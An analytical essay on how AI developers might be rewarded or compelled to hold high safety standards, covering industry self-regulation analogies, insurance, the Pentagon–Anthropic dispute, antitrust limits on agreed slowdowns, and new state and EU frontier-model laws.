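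Andrew King, co-author of the first Responsible Care study, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks, and give members a forum for changing the rules. The cases above suggest a slightly different list.

| Condition | Nuclear institute | FINRA | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI developers in late 2026 |
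|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Several dozen at its founding | No, over 3,000 | Fewer than 200 | Yes, six in the Accord |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Moderate | Strong | Partial |
| Observable conduct | Inspections by peers | Inspections and compulsory records | Public emissions data, but no compulsory inspections | Mostly limited to released models |
| Sanctions | Poor ratings, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Fines, bans and expulsion | None in practice | None in the Accord |
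| Credible regulator behind the programme | Yes, it can close a plant | Yes, the SEC | No | A task force with little formal power |

Having few companies is the condition that AI developers meet best. Six chief executives can easily meet, and each could follow what the other five were doing. A small group is not essential if the law makes membership compulsory, as it does for FINRA, but it matters more in a voluntary scheme. The Accord's membership is small partly because it leaves out every foreign developer.

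AI developers have only a partial stake in each other's safety. A catastrophe at one would probably bring strict laws for all, but after a smaller accident customers can move to a rival, which may come out ahead. Nuclear operators could not gain in this way because households could not switch to the power company in the next state. The chemical industry's experience also shows that companies with a shared reputation can protect it by reassuring the public without changing much else.

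King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required factories to publish their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of those industries, because outsiders have no comparable figures on what happens inside each company.

AI developers could copy the nuclear industry's ratings more easily than its other sanctions, because ratings need no new law. The six companies could agree to show one another their audit results once a year. This might embarrass a careless developer, but the case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant suggests that embarrassment would not be enough to change a profitable company.

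US developers need no licence to train or run a model, so the Super Intelligence Force cannot withdraw one. This is the most important difference from the nuclear industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the plant operators both knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant the next day.

AI developers today look more like chemical companies in the 1990s than nuclear operators in the 1980s.

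### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear operators hardly competed with one another, an advantage that AI developers cannot easily copy. Most were local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices to cover reasonable costs. An operator could therefore teach a neighbour to run its reactor more safely without losing anything, whereas an AI developer that shares a better way of training a safe model may also help a rival release sooner. Nuclear operators also had no prize for finishing first comparable to the one that drives the race in Gan's model.

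AI also changes much faster. US utilities had ordered their last reactors of that generation by the time the institute's inspections were routine, and inspectors could return after two years to find the same equipment. A leading AI model may be out of date within months, so a team that visited every two years would miss several generations, and the dangers it had learned to look for might no longer be the main ones. Detailed standards would go out of date just as quickly, which makes King's point about a forum for changing the rules more important for AI than for chemicals.

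Reactors are also easier to oversee than AI models because each one stays in one country, under one regulator, and its owner cannot hand out copies. An American institute could not inspect everyone who downloads an open-weight model, or the Chinese companies that develop several of the leading open-weight models.

The nuclear institute mostly inspected how people ran reactors and left reactor design to others. Its inspectors asked whether operators followed procedures, whether managers listened to bad news and whether the company fixed the faults it found. Those questions do not go out of date with each new AI model. A visiting team from rival developers could have asked them at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

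## What rewards a company for holding a higher standard

A US nuclear operator with good ratings pays less for insurance. AI developers have no such arrangement, so a developer that does more than the minimum has to hope that someone else will reward it. It benefits if the expected reward exceeds the added cost, which depends partly on whether outsiders can see that it is doing more.

Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and would earn the developer $100 million if buyers could verify that it works. If the chance of verification is 30%, the expected reward is $30 million and the developer loses $10 million on average. It breaks even at 40% and gains $10 million at 50%. The safeguard is equally good in every case, but its expected profit depends on how likely buyers are to be able to verify it. An audit that raised the chance from 30% to 50% would be worth buying at any price below $10 million.

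### Customers

Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability." His argument is most convincing for everyday failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that anyone can look up how often competing chatbots invent facts, and that a developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage.

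Customers are much less likely to reward work that prevents catastrophes. Trout suspects that companies neglect this work and cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey is indirect evidence because the researchers gave opinions about priorities and did not report what companies spend.

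A business that builds a model into its operations also has trouble judging the risks in advance, so some sellers now offer guarantees. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to cover certain customers' costs if someone sues them over copyright, and several start-ups sell insurance against AI errors. A guarantee is fairly good evidence of quality, because a seller that expected many claims could not afford to offer it. But the insurance covers only small and medium-sized accidents.

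Customers respond quickly to how capable a model is. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this growth disappointing by the company's standards and blames several unpopular models and a strong one from OpenAI. If he is right, Anthropic's top grade in the AI Safety Index did not make up for models that customers liked less.

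### Insurers

An insurer can inspect a developer in private and reward what it finds with a lower premium, which avoids the problem of proof. But a company that will not have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than offset this.

Insurance has a mixed record of making policyholders more careful. In one US study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to have made some companies more careless, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks made them more careful. In cybersecurity, insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information, which lowers the cost of a lawsuit but doesn't prevent attacks. Liability insurance also didn't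 prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, whose operators were covered.

Trout finds that insurers try hardest with a few large clients, because inspecting one big company costs less than inspecting hundreds of small ones. They also do more when a single claim could ruin them, because they cannot safely learn the right price from experience. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their clients, have the best record. Insurers do worse when the technology changes quickly, when criminals cause the damage or when claims arrive decades later.

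Frontier AI would give insurers a few large clients, but the technology changes fast and there are almost no past claims from which to calculate a price. Existing policies probably cover most of the small harms that AI has caused so far, but they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer that makes such a disaster less likely gets no discount, because no insurer is charging it for that risk.

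Trout doubts that the market will fix this unless a law requires developers to buy insurance, and he compares a bad version of that law with a good one.

| | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks, without the usual exclusions |
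| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Anyone, including a developer's own insurance subsidiary | Only outside insurers with high financial ratings |
| Likely result | The largest developers insure themselves, and other insurers wait for claims | One specialised insurer that inspects developers |

He would like developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. To push them to do so, the government would threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint scheme at higher prices.

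Such a policy would be expensive. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects few insurers to choose to offer much more than $500 million in coverage. If a $2 billion policy cost 10% of that amount a year, a discount of two percentage points would save a careful developer $40 million annually. That would pay for the safeguard in the first example within a year, even if customers didn't know it existed.

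Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products, though he says it did not fund the research. He sees little need to require anyone to buy insurance for ordinary product failures, so his argument does not simply serve his employer's interests. In 2025 he thought a sudden $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, might bankrupt Anthropic. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand. This strengthens Trout's conclusion that competition for customers distorts developers' choices more than the prospect of bankruptcy does.

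There may be a limit to how far insurance can reward a company for holding a higher standard. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Lawsuits

A careful developer should also have fewer accidents to pay for, but how much it saves depends on the legal rule. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%, cutting expected damage by $200 million a year. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so the safeguard saves it the whole $200 million.

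Under negligence law, exceeding the usual standard saves much less, because a developer that already matched its rivals would probably have won the case anyway. Trout adds that a single insurer covering the whole industry could have a reason to resist better safeguards under this rule, because one client's improvement would make the others look careless. Insurance combined with negligence law may therefore bring the weakest companies up to the usual standard without rewarding anyone for exceeding it.

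### Staff

A developer with a good reputation for safety can probably hire some people whom a careless one would lose. Employees can see much more of what a developer does than customers can, and they are hard to replace. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so an unhappy researcher there can move to a rival almost at once. Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

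Staff do not always use this power in favour of caution. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was soon reinstated. The two employees who later warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had much less effect. Staff get results when hundreds act together, and they may be more likely to do so for a popular leader than for a technical precaution. Many also own shares, which gives them a personal interest in fast growth.

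### The Pentagon dispute

Governments are unusually well placed to reward safety as customers, because they buy on a large scale and can demand to inspect what they buy. In 2026 the US government instead penalised a developer for keeping a stricter policy than the government wanted.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept that wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over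 Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from the later court opinion.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

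The Pentagon wanted the law, not a supplier, to limit how it could use the models. It also argued that it could not rely on Claude in military operations because of the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing the company for its views and had misused a law meant for real security threats.

The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk, which did not suggest "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

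On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had enough evidence to doubt Claude's reliability. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

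The lost contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the indirect losses could be much larger. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advises defence contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay buying. Some customers and recruits may have admired its refusal, but that gain is much harder to measure than a lost contract.

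The Pentagon could see exactly how Anthropic's policy differed from what it wanted, and disliked it. A smaller developer that depended on government work might not have survived the same decision. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Those contractors now have a reason to avoid usage limits that the Pentagon might object to.

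### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company gave some shares more votes than others. Before the sale, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had predicted that it would have to choose between doing this and putting shareholders first.

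Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares, explains who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so new shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters or replace most of the directors. But Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the structure protects the founders' judgement more firmly than any particular safety rule.

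Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives them a defence if they choose safety over profit, but it does not specify how much profit to give up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this legal structure.

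Shareholders with little voting power can still sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the pay of employees who hold shares. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing power, far more than the cash it holds, so it needs either fast-growing revenue or willing investors. Both are harder to get during a long pause.

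Investors did not initially treat the six-week training delay as a disaster. Amodei announced it on 30 November, and four days later the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Many other things move a share price, though, and investors may have expected six weeks to make little difference.

Going public also makes a company disclose more. Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing to risks, Nolan reports, and admitted that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". Investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing, which makes it more believable than a blog post. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every danger and promise very little. Mowshowitz, who has long worried about AI catastrophes, thinks Anthropic's filing plays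 down both the danger and how much the company would give up for safety.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a developer can raise standards across the industry by adopting a better practice that attracts customers or recruits, which gives rivals a reason to copy the practice.

This could work in the first example if the $100 million comes from rivals' customers and there is a 50% chance that buyers can verify the safeguard. A rival without the safeguard then expects to lose $50 million, so it spends $40 million to catch up. The leader loses its advantage, but the higher standard lasts because neither company can drop the safeguard without losing customers. If the chance of verification were 30%, the leader would not have adopted the safeguard in the first place.

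Anthropic's own practices are a fair test of the theory.

| Anthropic's practice | What rivals did |
|---|---|
| A published safety framework | Eleven other developers published one |
| Filters against help with chemical and biological weapons | Some introduced similar filters |
| A promise to pause | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta made similar promises; all four companies later weakened or dropped theirs |
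| A senior executive in charge of risk | None of the other eleven frameworks described one in detail by December 2025 |
| A programme against insider threats | None of the other 15 White House signatories had reported one by the end of 2024 |
| Contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon |
| A six-week training delay | Too early to tell |

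OpenAI's deal shows how quickly a rival can replace a company that declines certain uses, though it does not prove that OpenAI accepted every use Anthropic had refused.

Rivals mostly copied practices that outsiders could see and that cost few sales. They were slower to copy internal arrangements, and the promise that could have cost the most did not last at any company. This roughly matches what the reward condition predicts. Anthropic's example was not the only reason frameworks spread, because governments promoted them too.

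SaferAI's comparison found that Anthropic's framework still lacked some of its rivals' best commitments. If competition reliably spread good practice, Anthropic, the company that believes most in this effect, would have copied more of them.

### Whether a careful leader speeds up the race

Critics object that a safety-minded developer at the frontier still adds a competitor to the race. In Gan's model, adding a third racing lab makes a catastrophe much more likely. A profile reposted by Readwise describes Anthropic "sprinting" to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 while rivals rushed out their own models, four years after Amodei had in effect promised to slow down somewhat.

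The share offering gives the critics more evidence. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He adds that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. That condition on slowing down is hard to reconcile with the idea of a leader that acts first and waits for others to follow, although the training delay is a small exception.

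Good intentions don't remove the problem. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning groups each decide alone whether to do something risky. Suppose each developer is sincere and careful but still has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23%.

Anthropic's supporters reply that somebody else would have taken its place. Anthropic's existence probably helped if its staff and money would otherwise have gone to an equally fast but less careful developer. But if they would mostly have stayed out of frontier AI, the race would have had one fewer company without Anthropic. Nobody can know which would have happened. Anthropic's influence on other companies matters more to this argument than its own conduct, because a careful company adds to the competitive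 pressure on others even if it doesn't change their behaviour.

### Who else can lead

Besides setting an example, a leading company can make safeguards cheaper for its rivals. If Anthropic published a method that cut a rival's cost for the same safeguard from $40 million to $10 million, the rival would gain from adopting the safeguard even with a 30% chance of verification. Accepting outside checks raises that chance. But the company pays for research that benefits its competitors, which is one reason Trout expects developers to do too little of it.

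An industry body can make differences between members visible by ranking them, and penalize low standards by excluding the worst members. Trout sees the beginnings of this in the Frontier Model Forum but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the nuclear institute. A mutual insurer could do both. It would inspect and rank developers, and charge lower-ranked ones higher premiums. If the law required developers to have cover, any that the insurer refused would be unable to comply.

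A government can reward companies that hold a higher standard by buying from them, praising them, or protecting them, for example by capping their liability for accidents, though too low a cap would make them less careful. Praise costs the government nothing, but it doesn't single out the companies that do more when every company gets it, as all six signatories of the Accord did. Buying is the most powerful reward, and an agency could start by asking each supplier for its full audit report before signing a contract. After the Pentagon dispute, developers would also want some assurance that a stricter policy would not count against them.

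## When competition law limits what rivals may agree on safety

Companies that agree to slow down or hold back products may break competition law, whose purpose is to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. Yet agreeing to be careful is the obvious solution if nobody rewards a developer for being careful alone, and in race models a common rule does more for safety than anything one company can do.

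The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements "per se", mainly those to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, without weighing the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. If three developers promised one another to release no new model before June, a court could condemn the promise per se. If they shared the cost of a laboratory that tests whether models could help someone build biological weapons, the court would weigh the laboratory's effects on competition.

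Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because AI's worst harms would fall on people who hadn't bought the product, but he doesn't expect a company's lawyers to rely on that.

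Losing an antitrust suit is expensive because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Suppose four developers agree to delay their next models by three months, and each of 10 million subscribers would have valued the better model at an extra $5 a month. The subscribers' loss would be $150 million and the damages $450 million, which they could collect in full from any one of the four developers.

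### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines what developers might do together and how US courts would probably treat it. The ratings below simplify that analysis and extend it to a few cases it doesn't cover.

| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk | Safer if | Riskier if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Low | Companies share methods and finished results | They also reveal prices or release dates |
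| Sharing threat information | Low to moderate | Each company decides how to respond | They agree which customers to refuse |
| Common tests | Low | Each company decides what to do with its results | Rivals learn about one another's unreleased products |
| Agreed release conditions | Moderate to high | An open standards body writes them and companies are free to ignore them | Companies promise one another not to release a model that fails |
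| An agreed pause | High | A law requires it | Companies sign a contract to stop |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may keep companies from testing each other's unreleased models. That is plausible, but a developer also has a commercial reason not to show its next product to its closest rival.

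There is better evidence that the law has discouraged companies from sharing threat information. Chinese developers have been training models on the outputs of American ones, a form of copying called distillation. Each American company holds part of the evidence, such as suspicious accounts and patterns of use. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". These companies all wanted to stop the copying, so unwillingness is unlikely to explain their silence.

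Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to organisations that develop standards, and those that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks joint work on red-teaming and benchmarks would probably qualify. The act doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members may sell, so it doesn't protect most agreements to pause.

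Pauses also differ in risk. Felstead takes four versions of a pause from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and its rivals stop work on similar models.

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the companies sign a contract with one another, a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright.
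- If each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, they have a better argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still halt another's product.
- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

A joint release condition that stopped only the developer whose model had failed would probably be easier to defend than the auditor version, because that developer's rivals could keep selling.

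To make a pause hold, companies would need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, ways to check on one another and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use exactly these features to prove an agreement. Promises that are vague or that nobody enforces are therefore legally safer. The Accord carries little legal risk partly because it doesn't say when a company must hold back a model.

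### How European law differs

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts any agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve products or advance technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. A safety pause could qualify in principle, whereas an American court might refuse to hear the argument. But the companies would have to prove all four conditions, and a company that is wrong can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

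A separate EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements, but it covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the leading developers together probably exceed that. It also doesn't cover agreements to limit output.

Companies in Europe have had to assess their own agreements under competition law since 2004, but the European Commission can still give informal guidance, as it did in 2020 for drug makers dealing with shortages during the pandemic. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that Amodei's proposed waiver would have no European equivalent because Europe has "nobody to ask".

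The Commission has also punished companies for agreeing on a standard that was too low. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Competition law can therefore work against a lowest common denominator if companies agree not to exceed the minimum.

### The call for a slowdown and the lawsuit

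On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" to give work on preventing risks time to catch up. He wanted the US government to mediate between AI companies, or at least to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

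Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. Their proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and want triple damages and an order to stop it. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses.

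They also cite the waiver request as evidence. In their view, Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. If a court accepted this argument, companies would have a reason to stop asking whether their safety plans are lawful.

The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding among themselves how to respond to safety concerns, but they do not claim that the concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) and that companies may ask the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

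The plaintiffs may find the agreement itself hardest to prove. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that showing that competitors behaved alike isn't enough, because rivals often react to the same events in the same way. Three industry leaders who praise an essay have not obviously promised anything. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact, though the companies could have spent those weeks discussing testing methods rather than speed. The plaintiffs could present Anthropic's later training delay as the slowdown they predicted, while Anthropic could argue that it made the decision alone.

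The case seems to be at an early stage. There were no reports of a ruling by early December 2026.

### Guidance or an exemption

Companies have less official guidance than they had two years ago. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*, and were still working on it in July.

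A company can also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say. An answer often takes months, and even a favourable one leaves private plaintiffs free to sue.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 that would go further. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with biological and cyber weapons, theft by China and three other countries, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. The bill would let companies share information about these risks and coordinate delays to reduce them. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before any joint delay and, if sued, prove that they acted in good faith and only to address the risk. Proving that they acted only to address the risk could be hard, since a delay that makes a model safer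 may also save a company money or protect its lead.

The *Just Security* article makes the fullest case for the bill. Its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal, so they are not neutral, but they have a strong precedent. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the following year.

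The administration has been unsympathetic to a waiver. In September the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption", which is more than Amodei had asked for in his essay.

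Most antitrust experts also oppose an exemption, judging by a panel's answers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. The most common view was that courts can already tell honest safety work from collusion, but that official guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred to regulate AI directly. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that informal coordination would otherwise spread. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so the answers are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

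### Whether safety standards protect the largest companies

The word "moat-digging" refers to an older worry that large companies support safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. If a standard required tests that cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

Established companies have used safety standards in this way before. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits to vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and won in the Supreme Court in 1988.

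In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but points out that the man proposing a slowdown runs the company that is winning. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The investor David Sacks made a related complaint in August, saying that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

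Anthropic responds that it tries to support rules that burden the largest developers most. A post written on the company's behalf and archived by The Code cites California's SB 53, which it describes as completely exempting companies with revenue below $500 million. This overstates the exemption. Smaller developers of frontier models escape the most demanding duties but still have to publish basic reports. The post adds that Anthropic has argued for stricter government testing of frontier models than of less advanced ones.

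This is a good reply when legislators set the threshold. It is weaker for a voluntary standard, because the companies that write the standard also decide whom to exempt. Exempting small companies is also risky, since one of them could build a dangerous model.

A slowdown that covered only the leaders would help smaller rivals catch up. A standard is more likely to entrench the leaders when newcomers must obey it without having helped write it, or when large customers refuse to buy from companies that don't follow it. Writing the standard through an open process and setting lower requirements for less capable models would answer much of the criticism.

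Unclear law can also protect large companies. The investment firm a16z told the agencies that small companies may give up lawful cooperation because they can't bear the legal risk. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members, and clear guidance might make it easier for start-ups to take part in joint safety work.

### Law or unwillingness

Competition law explains little of the weakness in the standards developers have already agreed on. It didn't stop six rivals from committing to teams, auditors and board committees in the Accord. They could probably also have promised to publish their audit results, or to let auditors judge whether the controls were good enough, because neither promise would limit what anyone sells. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument over a waiver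 suggests. The law also didn't make companies weaken their individual promises to pause.

Competition law matters much more for an agreement on speed, where the race models show the largest benefit. A company that signed a binding pause with its rivals would take a serious legal risk, and the *Buist* case followed within a week of a few public statements. The fear of legal action is real, but it didn't stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from working together for weeks without a waiver.

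An antitrust exemption would remove the legal risk, but it would not make any company sign an agreement. Each company would still have to trust its rivals to stop, and would lose revenue by stopping. *Just Security* calls antitrust fears a central obstacle but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also get in the way.

The companies could easily show how willing they are to cooperate on safety by drafting a common release test and asking the Department of Justice to review it. Felstead knew of no developer that had requested such a review by November 2025, although Anthropic had been asking for clearer rules since 2024. If the department approved the test and the companies still didn't adopt it, they would have trouble blaming competition law.

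## How law and outside bodies can hold up the minimum standard

A government can order developers to take steps, such as a pause, that they could not agree on among themselves without risking a breach of competition law. The governments that have acted so far have required much less than a pause. Each large developer must write a safety policy, publish it or give it to a regulator, and follow it, but the developer decides most of its content.

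### Laws that turn a company's policy into a duty

The first American law of this kind, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including their danger thresholds, their safeguards, their security for unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, although the law does not require them to use any.

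The office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in a press release on the California State Senate website that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments, and that the law would codify these to create a level playing field.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York has two tools that California lacks. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. And under the New York State Senate's *Large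 frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the costs to operate a frontier model in the state. This amounts to registration, since the developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must convince the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

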